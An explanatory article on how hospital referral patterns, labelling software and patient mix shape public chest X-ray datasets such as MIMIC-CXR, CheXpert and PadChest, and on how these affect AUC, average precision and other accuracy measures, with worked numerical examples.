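# How the hospital where chest X-rays are collected shapes datasets and limits what models learn from them

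## Chest X-ray datasets and the measures used to test models

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. On new images from the same hospital, the network gave an X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without it 80% of the time. On images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, it did so 72% of the time.

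The network had learned from images of one hospital's patients, taken on that hospital's machines and described by its radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. At another hospital, the patients, machines and radiologists usually all differ at once. To work out which difference worsens the network's performance, readers need to know something about what the images show, how researchers turn a hospital's archive into training data, and what the accuracy figures measure.

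### What a chest X-ray shows

On a chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, air-filled lung looks dark because it stops few X-rays, while bone, the heart and fluid stop more and look pale. Most disease therefore appears as a pale area where the lung should be dark. In consolidation, fluid or pus fills the air spaces, as happens in pneumonia. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. A pneumothorax, air that has leaked out of the lung and let it collapse, is one of the few findings that darken the image.

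Different diseases can look the same on a chest X-ray. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, separate findings, which an observer can see in the image, from diagnoses such as pneumonia, which also depend on symptoms, laboratory tests and the doctor's judgement. They doubt that a model given only the image can match doctors on diagnoses.

The patient's position affects how large the heart looks on the film. Patients who can stand go to the radiology department and face the detector while the beam enters from behind, which makes a PA (postero-anterior, or back-to-front) film. For patients too ill to stand, staff bring a portable machine to the bed, put the detector behind the patient's back and send the beam in from the front, which makes an AP (antero-posterior) film. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so on an AP film it is farther from the detector and its shadow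 is larger. The shadow is wider than the heart by a factor of D / (D − d), where D is the distance from the X-ray source to the detector and d the distance from the heart to the detector. With typical round figures, a heart 13 cm wide casts a shadow of 13.4 cm on a standing film (D = 180 cm, d = 6 cm) and 15.3 cm on a bedside film (D = 100 cm, d = 15 cm).

Radiologists allow for the heart looking larger on an AP film. A model that has seen few AP films may not, and Bustos and colleagues warn that it could report cardiomegaly when the projection alone explains the heart's size. In a standing patient, an effusion sinks to the base of the lung and curves up the chest wall, but in a patient lying down it spreads out and makes the whole side hazy. At some hospitals, most films are taken at the bedside. Of the 39,574 Mount Sinai films with a recorded machine type, 31,838 (80%) were portable.

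### From hospital archive to dataset

Hospitals store X-rays in a digital archive, and a radiologist writes a report on each examination. Researchers make a dataset by exporting both. For *MIMIC-CXR*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) searched the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston for every patient who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then exported all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same years. They replaced names with random numbers, shifted the dates, and blacked out any identifying text that a machine had stamped into the picture. They discarded films of other body parts but filtered nothing else, so the dataset includes badly positioned and partly cropped images, as daily practice does. Other teams altered the images more. For *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) shrank images from roughly 3,000 by 2,000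 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024.

Each image then needs labels, but labelling hundreds of thousands of films by hand would take too much of doctors' time, so software extracts the labels from radiologists' reports. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that looks for 14 observations in the report's concluding section, using a long list of phrases that radiologists drew up. The program uses rules about grammar to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, then combines the mentions into one label per observation. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if there is an uncertain mention but no positive one, negative if every mention is negative, and blank if the report leaves the observation out. In one of the paper's examples, the radiologist describes a diffuse pattern that "can be seen with an atypical infection" and adds "no focal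 consolidation". The program labels lung opacity positive, pneumonia uncertain and consolidation negative, and leaves oedema (fluid in the lung) blank.

The order of the rules matters. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" expresses doubt, but a program that looked for negations first would treat "exclude" as a negation and label the pneumothorax as absent. The software still makes mistakes. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report from the Boston collection that the software labelled as pneumonia, although the report concludes that nothing suggests pneumonia.

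Five public collections recur throughout the research:

- ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients from the NIH Clinical Center, a research hospital. Wang and colleagues extended it from ChestX-ray8.
- CheXpert has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital in California, both inpatients and outpatients. *CheXpert Plus* (2024) added the text of the reports and patient demographics.
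- MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 images of 65,379 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess, all of whom had come through its emergency department. A third of the images are portable AP films.
- PadChest has more than 160,000 images of 67,000 patients from the San Juan hospital in Alicante, Spain. Physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand and a neural network trained on those did the rest. *PadChest-GR* (2024) is a smaller set of frontal films from the same source, with findings that radiologists have reviewed.
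- The Indiana University collection, also called OpenI, has 7,470 images and 3,955 reports from two hospital systems, according to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*. Annotators coded its reports by hand.

Before training, researchers divide the patients into groups. For ChestX-ray14, Wang and colleagues put about 70% into training, 10% into validation (for adjusting the model's settings) and 20% into testing. They divided the films by patient because each person had between three and four on average. If a person's films were in both the training and test groups, a network could score well by matching the ribs or the pacemaker from the training films.

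### The measures

Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have pneumonia. A model gives each film a score, and its users choose an operating threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. With invented but plausible numbers, the results might be these:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
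| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have pneumonia, here 100 / 1,000 = 10%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model flags, 80 / 100 = 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia whom the model does not flag, 810 / 900 = 90%. Positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia, 80 / 170 = 47%.

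Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table, so the ratio of sick to well patients does not affect them directly. Positive predictive value uses a row, so it depends heavily on that ratio. At a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, a model with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity produces 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value falls to 7.5%.

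All of these figures except prevalence change with the threshold. AUC, the area under the curve of sensitivity against the false-positive rate, takes every threshold into account. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, counting a tie as half. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The table has 100 images with the finding and 900 without it, which form 90,000 such pairs. If the model gave only yes-or-no answers, it would order 80 × 810 = 64,800 pairs correctly and tie on 23,400, for an AUC of (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85.

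Average precision focuses on the images that have the finding. To calculate it, researchers rank all the images from the highest score to the lowest, compute the precision down to each image that has the finding, and take the mean of those values. For example, if five images are ranked in the order sick, well, sick, well, well, the precision is 1 at the first sick image and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83.

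The chance level of average precision, unlike that of AUC, depends on prevalence. If a model scores patients at random, any top slice of its ranking contains about the same proportion of sick patients as the whole group, so its average precision is about equal to the prevalence. An average precision of 0.30 is three times chance in the 1,000 patients above, where prevalence is 10%, and thirty times chance at a hospital where it is 1%. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, ranked competition entries by average precision because, they argued, the large number of negative images can make AUC misleading for rare findings. That is a fair reason to prefer average precision within one test set, but between hospitals it can fall simply because the finding is rarer.

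Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the disease. Expected calibration error, a common summary that Dong and colleagues also report, groups the predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. If the model in the table gave all 170 flagged patients a 60% risk and all the others 5%, the observed frequencies would be 47% and 2.4% and the error about 0.04. AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every predicted risk makes a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated, but the AUC stays the same because the order of the patients does not change.

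### Internal and external tests

A site here means the hospital, or the unit within it, where a set of images was taken. An internal test uses held-out images from the site or sites that supplied the training data, while an external test uses images from a site that supplied none of that data. The Mount Sinai network's 80% came from an internal test and its 72% from an external one. If a model is trained on pooled images from two hospitals and tested on held-out images from the same two, the test is still internal.

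A model's test result can become outdated even at the hospital where it was obtained. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first collection of patients from their institution and 0.67 on a second, which extended almost eleven months further into the pandemic.

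External test results can be hard to interpret. In one part of their competition, Dong and colleagues trained models on PadChest, tested them internally on PadChest-GR and tested them externally on images from the NIH collection. The external set had 79 images, which the organisers had picked because each showed at least one of six rare findings. Results from such a small, selected set can warn of problems with transfer between hospitals, but they cannot show precisely how much performance drops. The cause of a lower external score is also unclear, because the patients, the machines and the people who assigned the labels all differ between the two sets.

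### Three kinds of shift, and sicker patients

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, treat a population's data as pairs of an image x and a label y from a joint distribution. With the site written in, this is p(x, y | site), the probability of meeting a given image together with a given label at that hospital. It factors in two ways:

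p(x, y | site) = p(y | site) · p(x | y, site) = p(x | site) · p(y | x, site)

A diagnostic model estimates p(y | x), the probability of the label given the image, from the image-label pairs at its training site. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) classify differences between datasets by which part of the distribution changes.

In prevalence shift, p(y | site) changes while p(x | y) stays fixed, so the disease looks the same but is more or less common. The correct prediction for the same image still changes. Suppose a certain shadow is five times as frequent in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Where prevalence is 10%, the odds of pneumonia given that shadow are 5 × 1/9, a probability of 36%. Where prevalence is 1%, they are 5 × 1/99, a probability of 5%. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical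 imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) instead defines prevalence shift with p(y | x) held fixed. Both definitions can hold only if images separate sick from well perfectly. The usual correction, which reweights predictions by the ratio of prevalences, requires p(x | y) to stay fixed, as in Castro and colleagues' definition.

Acquisition shift is a difference in machines, positioning or image processing that makes the same chest look different in an X-ray. It can occur within one hospital. PadChest contains images from two makes of scanner, about 60% from one and 40% from the other, and Roschewitz and colleagues varied that mixture to create artificial shifts in their experiments.

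In labelling shift, which Castro and colleagues call annotation shift, p(y | x, site) differs between hospitals, so the same image would get a different label elsewhere. Hospitals may follow different grading policies, or trainees may do the grading at one and senior radiologists at another. How researchers handle uncertain labels can have the same effect. In CheXpert's training data, 2.4% of studies are positive for pneumonia and another 8.3% are uncertain, so counting the uncertain ones as positive raises the apparent prevalence to 10.8%, even though the images and reports are unchanged.

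Patients may also differ in severity between hospitals. Pneumonia that fills half a lung is easier to see than a faint patch at its base, and a hospital that receives sicker people has more of the easily seen cases. This changes p(x | y, site) even if the machines are identical. Castro and colleagues use the term manifestation shift for cases where the disease takes a different form in the body, and they argue that nobody can correct for it without strong assumptions about the difference.

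Real hospitals can differ in several of these ways at once. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* reports that 33.3% of MIMIC-CXR training images are labelled "no finding", against 8.9% in CheXpert, and 22.4% are labelled with lung opacity, against 49.4%. Closely related software produced both sets of labels, so much of the gap must come from the patients or from how the radiologists wrote their reports. Label counts alone can't show which. The model's scores may not show it either, because, as Roschewitz and colleagues point out, a change of scanner can shift them in much the same way as a change in prevalence. If a hospital mistakes a scanner effect for a rise in disease and adjusts the predicted risks to match, it could make them worse.

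## How referral decides who is X-rayed at each hospital

Much of the difference between two hospitals' X-rays arises before a patient reaches either hospital. A person with a cough may wait for it to pass, see a family doctor or go to an emergency department. The family doctor may treat the cough or send the patient to a hospital, which may send the patient on to another. Together, these decisions form the referral filter. A hospital's dataset contains only people who came through this filter and whom a doctor there sent for a chest X-ray.

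### From symptom to teaching hospital

In *The Ecology of Medical Care*, Kerr White, Franklin Williams and Bernard Greenberg (1961) estimated that in an average month, about 750 of every 1,000 adults have an illness or injury, 250 see a physician, 9 enter hospital, 5 are referred to another physician and 1 goes to a university medical centre. According to *Estudios de ecología de la atención médica* by Spinelli, Trotta and colleagues (2023), the data came from a survey of white Americans between 1928 and 1931 and a survey of England and Wales between 1946 and 1950.

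Different people drop out at each step. Most of the 500 who feel ill but see no physician have something minor, though some cannot afford a doctor or reach one. Physicians treat the great majority of the other 250 outside hospital. A healthy 30-year-old with mild pneumonia often goes home with antibiotics, sometimes without an X-ray, and so never appears in a hospital's archive. A general hospital, which mainly serves the local population, treats common illnesses and refers patients who need a specialist or an unusual operation. It also keeps some of its sickest patients because they might not survive the transfer. Only one of the 750 adults who felt ill reaches a teaching hospital, which is tied to a medical school or research institute.

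Forty years later, Green, Fryer and colleagues (2001) repeated the exercise in *The Ecology of Medical Care Revisited*, using US data mostly from 1996. They estimated that in a month, 800 of 1,000 people have symptoms, 217 visit a physician's office, 21 visit a hospital outpatient clinic and 13 visit an emergency department. Eight are admitted to hospital, and 0.7 to an academic medical centre.

The similarity to the 1961 figures is partly luck, because the two studies counted different things. Green and colleagues included children, whereas White's group left out everyone under 16. Green's group also counted admissions to academic centres instead of referrals, and estimated that number by multiplying all hospital patients by the academic centres' share of admissions. They gave no figure for referrals to specialists, because the data were sparse and doctors disagreed about what a referral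 was. They had no national survey of symptoms, so they took the midpoint of two diary studies, one of children and young adults (77% with symptoms) and one of older people (83%).

They also warned against treating the groups as subsets of one another, although White's diagram of nested boxes makes them look that way. Many people enter hospital through the emergency department without first seeing a family doctor. Patients therefore reach hospital by several routes, and a dataset's population depends on which routes its patients took.

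Referral filters patients more strongly in some countries than in others. Austrians may go to any level of care without a referral, and *Unregulated access to health-care services is associated with overutilization* reports that 0.31% of people over 15 had a stay in an academic centre in one month of 2011, 4.4 times the US rate. The estimate is imprecise because few respondents had such a stay (confidence interval 0.07% to 0.56%). In South Korea, according to *The ecology of medical care in Korea*, patients get referral slips easily and choose hospitals freely. Even in the United States, a teaching hospital rarely treats only referred patients. The Midwestern academic centre in *Conceptualizing lifer versus destination patients for optimized care delivery* gives some of its patients primary care, some specialist care and some both. Knowing that a dataset comes from a teaching hospital is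 therefore only weak evidence of how its patients got there.

### How referral changes prevalence

Suppose 1,000 patients see their family doctors with chest symptoms, and 20 of them (2%) have pneumonia. The doctors refer half of the patients with pneumonia and 5% of the others to a general hospital. The hospital receives 10 patients with pneumonia and 49 without, so prevalence there is about 17%. It then refers 40% of its pneumonia patients and 10% of the others to a teaching hospital, which receives on average 4 patients with pneumonia and 4.9 without, a prevalence of about 45%.

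Each step multiplies the odds of disease by a ratio:

odds after referral = odds before referral × r₁ / r₀

Here r₁ is the fraction of patients with the disease who pass the step, and r₀ is the fraction of patients without it who pass. The starting odds are 20 to 980, or 0.0204. The first step multiplies them by 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 and the second by 0.40 / 0.10 = 4, which gives odds of 0.816, or a prevalence of 45%. Referral affects prevalence only through the ratio r₁ / r₀, so if the family doctors sent twice as many of both groups, the general hospital would be busier but its prevalence would stay at 17%.

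The ratio can also be below 1. A general hospital may treat nearly all of its own pneumonia and refer mainly patients with cancer or a rare lung disease. If it referred 5% of its pneumonia patients and 20% of the others, pneumonia prevalence at the teaching hospital would fall from 17% to about 5%. A teaching hospital can therefore have an unusually large share of one disease and very little of another. The patients it receives may also be sicker than those who stay at the general hospital, which affects how hard their disease is to see.

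### Berkson's selection effect

If either of two diseases can bring a person into hospital, referral can also make them look related among patients even when they are unrelated in the population. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described this effect in 1946, using gallbladder inflammation and diabetes as his example.

For a chest X-ray version, suppose that 2% of 10,000 people have pneumonia and 10% have an enlarged heart, and that the two conditions are independent. Of the people with only pneumonia, 50% go to hospital, compared with 20% of those with only an enlarged heart and 5% of those with neither. Of the people with both, 50% go because of the pneumonia and 20% of the rest go because of the heart, for a total of 60%.

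| | People | Share who enter hospital | Hospital patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and enlarged heart | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Pneumonia only | 180 | 50% | 90 |
| Enlarged heart only | 980 | 20% | 196 |
| Neither | 8,820 | 5% | 441 |

In the population, 10% of people have an enlarged heart, whether or not they have pneumonia. In the hospital, 12 of the 102 patients with pneumonia (12%) have one, compared with 196 of the 637 without pneumonia (31%). A model trained on these patients could treat an enlarged heart as evidence against pneumonia, which would be wrong at a family doctor's clinic in the same town.

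Admission can also create a positive link between two conditions. Suppose that doctors treat pneumonia at home unless the patient also has an enlarged heart, so that 60% of people with both conditions enter hospital and 5% of everyone else. The hospital then has 21 pneumonia patients, and 12 of them (57%) have an enlarged heart, compared with 10% of its other patients. Models trained at two hospitals with identical populations could therefore learn opposite associations, because the hospitals' doctors admit people for different reasons. The decision to order an X-ray has the same effect, so including outpatients in a dataset does not remove the problem.

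### Who has an X-ray in each part of a hospital

A hospital is itself several populations. The table gives the usual pattern, though units overlap and hospitals vary.

| Source of the film | Who has the X-ray | Common reasons | Treatment already visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor's referral | People who can walk in, with mild or lasting symptoms | Cough that won't go away, possible pneumonia | Usually none |
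| Outpatient clinic | People with a known disease | Follow-up of cancer, heart or lung disease; checks before surgery | Surgical clips, pacemakers, implanted ports for drugs |
| Emergency department | People with sudden illness or injury | Breathlessness, chest pain, fever, a fall | Older implants; now and then a breathing tube from the ambulance |
| Ward | Inpatients, including those who have just had surgery | New fever, fluid around the lungs, checks after a procedure | Feeding tubes, chest drains, lines into large veins |
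| Intensive care | Patients who are unstable or on a ventilator | Position of tubes and lines, change since the last film | Breathing tube, several lines, drains, monitor leads |

Patients in different hospital units differ by age and race as well as by illness. Green and colleagues found that about 13 in 1,000 people visit an emergency department in a month, with almost no difference between children and adults or between Black and white Americans. Hospital outpatient clinics saw 8 in 1,000 children and 26 in 1,000 adults, and 16 in 1,000 Black people compared with 23 in 1,000 white people. These figures are for visits, not X-rays, but they suggest that clinic films would over-represent some groups in a way that emergency films would not.

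The proportion of bedside films roughly indicates how many patients were too ill to go to the radiology department. At Mount Sinai, portable machines took four in five films. Johnson and colleagues count 126,292 portable AP images in MIMIC-CXR, about half of its frontal films. Based on the counts in Bustos and colleagues, only about 17% of adult frontal films in PadChest are AP.

Very ill patients also have more films each, so a finding can be more common among films than among patients. If 10 of 100 patients have a pleural effusion and stay in hospital with a film every day for ten days, while the other 90 have a single film, then 10% of the patients have an effusion but 100 of the 190 films (53%) show one. Real datasets show a milder form of this. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) reports that 68% of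 the patients in its training set had a finding at some point, whereas 77% of the examinations had one. Both figures seem to count medical devices as findings. MIMIC-CXR has about 3.5 examinations per patient and PadChest 1.6, although one PadChest patient had more than 100.

### The patients in the main datasets

The four large public collections drew on different parts of this system. The percentages below come from label counts in the papers led by Wang, Irvin, Johnson and Bustos. They are shares of images for ChestX-ray14 and shares of examinations for the others. The CheXpert percentages cover its training set, and uncertain labels do not count as positive.

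| Dataset and site | Units | Entry route | Years | No finding | Pneumonia | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, NIH Clinical Center | Research hospital | Research patients whose reports mention a listed disease | 1992–2015 | 53.9% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| CheXpert, Stanford Hospital | Inpatient and outpatient centres | Chest X-ray at any of these centres | 2002–2017 | 8.9% | 2.4% | 40.3% |
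| MIMIC-CXR, Beth Israel Deaconess | All departments | Chest X-ray in the emergency department, then all others from the same years | 2011–2016 | 33.0% | 6.9% | 23.3% |
| PadChest, San Juan, Alicante | Whole hospital, including children and bedside films | Any chest X-ray with a radiologist's report | 2009–2017 | 34.4% | 5.4% | 7.8% |

People go to the NIH Clinical Center to take part in medical research. Most already have a diagnosis, but some are healthy volunteers. Pneumonia is rare there and tumours are common. Radiologists reported a mass on 5.1% of the images, against about 0.9% of examinations at San Juan. The paper prints eight sample reports, one for each disease in the original list, and six of them compare the film with an earlier one. Two mention cancer that has spread to the lungs, and another describes a lung that collapsed after a biopsy. Eight hand-picked reports are weak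 evidence, but they are consistent with a hospital that follows patients through long treatment.

The "no finding" share at NIH needs more caution. Wang and colleagues built the original collection by searching the archive, and they included a film only if its report named at least one of eight diseases, even just to rule it out. In their first version, 77% of images were normal. After they added six diseases and updated the labelling software, the share without a finding fell to 54%, although the hospital's patients had not changed.

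Stanford's films show much more disease. Besides the high rate of effusions, 56.4% of the examinations have the label "support devices" (tubes, lines and implants), compared with 28.8% in MIMIC-CXR. The collection includes outpatient centres, but since most of its films show a device, it probably consists largely of inpatients. Some of the gap may come from the reports, since a radiologist may not mention a pacemaker that has been there for years.

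San Juan is a university hospital, but its films look like those of a general hospital. The median age is 62, and a third of the examinations are normal. The most frequent diagnosis, found in 13% of examinations, is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways that is common in older smokers. Curved spines and stretched aortas are among the ten most common findings. Pneumonia is more than four times as common as in the NIH set but effusions are less common, so the four datasets can't be ranked on a single scale from "healthier" to "sicker" hospitals.

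Collections from other countries reflect other ways of selecting patients. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) takes some of its extra training images from VinDr-CXR, which comes from two large hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam, one military and one attached to the medical university. The Brazilian set BRAX has about 41,000 images from Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein, a private hospital in São Paulo. Most Brazilians rely on the public health service, so who appears in BRAX probably depends partly on money or insurance.

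Tuberculosis screening should not involve a referral filter, because a screening programme X-rays people who have not sought care. Rafferty and Rajan note that researchers assembled the small datasets from Montgomery County, Maryland, and Shenzhen, China, specifically for tuberculosis screening. But the public tuberculosis datasets do not have the prevalence of a screened population. In the Korean Institute of Tuberculosis collection that Bustos and colleagues describe, 3,828 of 10,848 images (35%) show signs of the disease, far more than a programme would find in the general public. A model could do well on such a dataset and still raise mostly false alarms in a real programme.

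### Emergency or intensive care: the origin of MIMIC-CXR

Researchers disagree about which patients are in MIMIC-CXR. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) describes the dataset's images as coming from intensive-care patients, and Rafferty and Rajan call the collection "specifically ICU data". *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024), a review, says the records come from the emergency department.

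According to the dataset's official documentation, *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024), patients were included if they had an X-ray in the emergency department, but their films could come from any unit. A routine clinic film from 2012 is in the dataset if the same person came to the emergency department with chest pain in 2015 and was X-rayed there.

Both mistakes are easy to make. MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a name the X-ray collection shares with related databases. The MIMIC website describes the X-ray set as studies of patients "presenting to" the emergency department.

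*The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2024) matched the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR to records of emergency visits and found 77,912 examinations, for 46,106 patients, that took place during such a visit. That is 34% of the collection's 227,835 examinations, but it must be an undercount, because the selection rule required each of the 65,379 patients to have had at least one X-ray in the emergency department. The 19,273 patients without a match therefore add at least one emergency examination each, which brings the total to at least 97,000, or about 43%.

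The rest came from wards, intensive care and clinics, in unknown proportions. Some came from intensive care, because staff who checked the images for private information found location stamps such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). Patients who came only for planned surgery, or who went straight from another hospital to intensive care, are missing unless they also had an emergency X-ray in those six years. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR therefore learns from some intensive-care X-rays, but not from a representative sample of intensive-care patients.

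Johnson and colleagues further selected the reports in the official MIMIC-CXR test set so that every finding would appear often enough to measure. In that set, 89% of examinations have a finding, compared with 77% in the training set. Even an internal test on MIMIC-CXR therefore uses a different mix of patients from the training data.

The image information in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2024) includes the type of examination, the view and whether the patient was upright or lying down, but not the hospital unit. Portable films don't reliably identify intensive-care patients, since emergency departments and wards take them too. To study intensive-care films alone, a researcher would have to match the time of each X-ray to the hospital's record of where the patient was.

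## Why a dataset can look easier or harder than another

The same model can score well at one hospital and badly at another just because the patients differ. Advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease, and disease is easier to rule out in a normal chest than in one with scars, fluid and tubes. This change in a test's measured accuracy with the mix of patients is called the spectrum effect.

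### Where the idea comes from

In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a study needs a broad range of people both with and without the disease, or the test will seem better than it is at both confirming disease and ruling it out. Doctors had hoped that carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood, would reveal bowel cancer, and that the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which stains white blood cells, would reveal bacterial infection. Both tests disappointed after a promising start. Ransohoff and Feinstein thought that a wider range of patients, or diagnoses made independently of the test result, might have prevented this.

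Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, use a simulation to explain the mechanism. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and doctors set a cutoff for diagnosing them. Radiologists, for example, usually call a heart enlarged when its shadow is wider than half the chest. A test measures the underlying quantity with some error, and the error changes the result mainly for people close to the cutoff.

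The simulation gave each person a true value and counted everyone at 7 or above as diseased. Shifting the whole population's values down made the disease rarer. It also left most of the remaining sick people just above the cutoff, where the test easily missed them, and most healthy people far below it. Sensitivity therefore fell and specificity rose, each varying by about 30 percentage points over the simulated range. In a second version, the population's values formed two separate humps, as can happen when researchers take sick people from a hospital and healthy ones from the community. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity was 85% in the first version and 98% in the second, and specificity was 95% in the first and 99% in the second.

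The effect is less regular in real tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. At that rate, it would be 2 to 10 points lower in a hospital where 25% of patients have a disease than in a clinic where 5% do.

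A test's specificity can vary widely between healthcare settings. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* pools patient-level data on 11 strategies for deciding who can safely skip a scan for a blood clot in the lung. Sensitivity stayed above 93% in every setting, but specificity ranged from 67.4% to 7.9% and was lower where clots were more common. Several of the strategies use D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting that also rises with infection, cancer and surgery, so many hospital patients without a clot test positive, while a healthy person at a family doctor's clinic usually would not.

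### Two overlapping bell curves

A small calculation separates the effect of sicker cases from that of sicker controls, the patients without the disease. Suppose a model's scores for patients with pneumonia follow a bell curve with mean μ1 and standard deviation σ1, and its scores for controls follow one with mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0. The difference between a random case's score and a random control's also follows a bell curve, with mean μ1 − μ0 and standard deviation √(σ1² + σ0²). AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

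AUC = Φ((μ1 − μ0) / √(σ1² + σ0²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Let every standard deviation be 1, so that the denominator is 1.41. Advanced pneumonia scores 2 on average, early pneumonia 1, healthy controls 0, and controls with some other chest illness 0.7. The operating threshold is 1.

| Cases | Controls | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
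| Advanced | Healthy | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Early | Healthy | 50% | 84% | 0.76 |
| Advanced | Sick | 84% | 62% | 0.82 |
| Early | Sick | 50% | 62% | 0.58 |

Every row uses the same scoring rule, but someone who saw only the AUCs might conclude that the first row describes an excellent model and the last a nearly useless one.

AUC does not depend directly on prevalence. If a hospital had twice as many pneumonia patients, with the same proportions of early and advanced disease, the AUC would stay the same. In practice prevalence seldom changes alone, because the referral patterns that bring more cases to a hospital also change how ill the cases and controls are.

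For a mixed group, the AUC is the average of the values in the table, weighted by how often each pairing occurs. At a hypothetical general hospital where 30% of pneumonia cases are advanced and 80% of controls are healthy, the AUC is 0.24 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.82 + 0.56 × 0.76 + 0.14 × 0.58 = 0.78. At a teaching hospital where 70% of cases are advanced and only 20% of controls are healthy, it is 0.77. The teaching hospital's advanced cases make the test easier, but its sick controls make it harder by almost the same amount. Equal AUCs at two hospitals are therefore weak evidence that their patients are alike.

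If a researcher takes the cases from the teaching hospital and the controls from the general one, the AUC rises to 0.85, higher than at either hospital. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns students about this design, because people who sample cases and controls separately tend to pick patients whose condition is more clear-cut than in practice. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when the cases come from an ear, nose and throat clinic and the controls from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, they are 72% and 92%.

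An average can also hide large differences between patients at one hospital. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested CheXNet, a network trained on ChestX-ray14, at a university hospital in Munich. One of their test sets had 1,476 films with a pneumothorax on one side and 4,782 without, all taken with the patient lying down. The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 across three groups of pneumothorax size and was highest when the gap between lung and chest wall was wider than 2 cm.

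Treatment affected the AUC more than the size of the pneumothorax did. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by putting a drain into the chest, and 73% of the cases had one, compared with 13% of the controls. When the researchers kept only cases with a drain and controls without one, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.88, depending on size. With only untreated cases and controls who had a drain, it was 0.48 to 0.59, which is close to guessing. The network had learned to use the drain as a shortcut. An alarm would be most useful for untreated patients, but a test set full of treated patients is a poor measure of how well the network works on them.

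Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026) similarly argue in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* that strong average scores on public datasets can hide weaker results in medically important situations. They take each patient's history from discharge summaries written before the X-ray.

### Accuracy by care setting

Family doctors' patients are mostly well or mildly ill, so it should be easy for a model to recognise their normal X-rays and hard for it to detect their disease. In *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, Miró Catalina, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial program, ChestEye, at a primary-care centre in Catalonia that takes the chest X-rays for an area of 125,000 people. The manufacturer had trained it on more than 300,000 images. Of 471 patients who agreed to take part, 278 had a usable X-ray and report, and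 the radiologist found nothing abnormal in 144 of them (52%).

Averaged over conditions, sensitivity was 0.48 and specificity 0.98. The program found half of the 30 consolidations, 4 of the 10 pleural effusions and 2 of the 20 cases of emphysema (damaged, over-inflated lung). It also marked 37 nodules where the radiologist reported three, and none of its marks matched the radiologist's. In one film, it marked the patient's nipples as nodules.

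The study also reports an average accuracy of 0.95, which overstates how well the model detects disease. For consolidation, accuracy was 0.89, the same as a program that never reported consolidation would have achieved on these films. The low sensitivity is consistent with disease being milder in primary care but doesn't prove it, because many conditions had only one to three cases (the confidence interval for average sensitivity is 0.30 to 0.66) and nobody graded severity.

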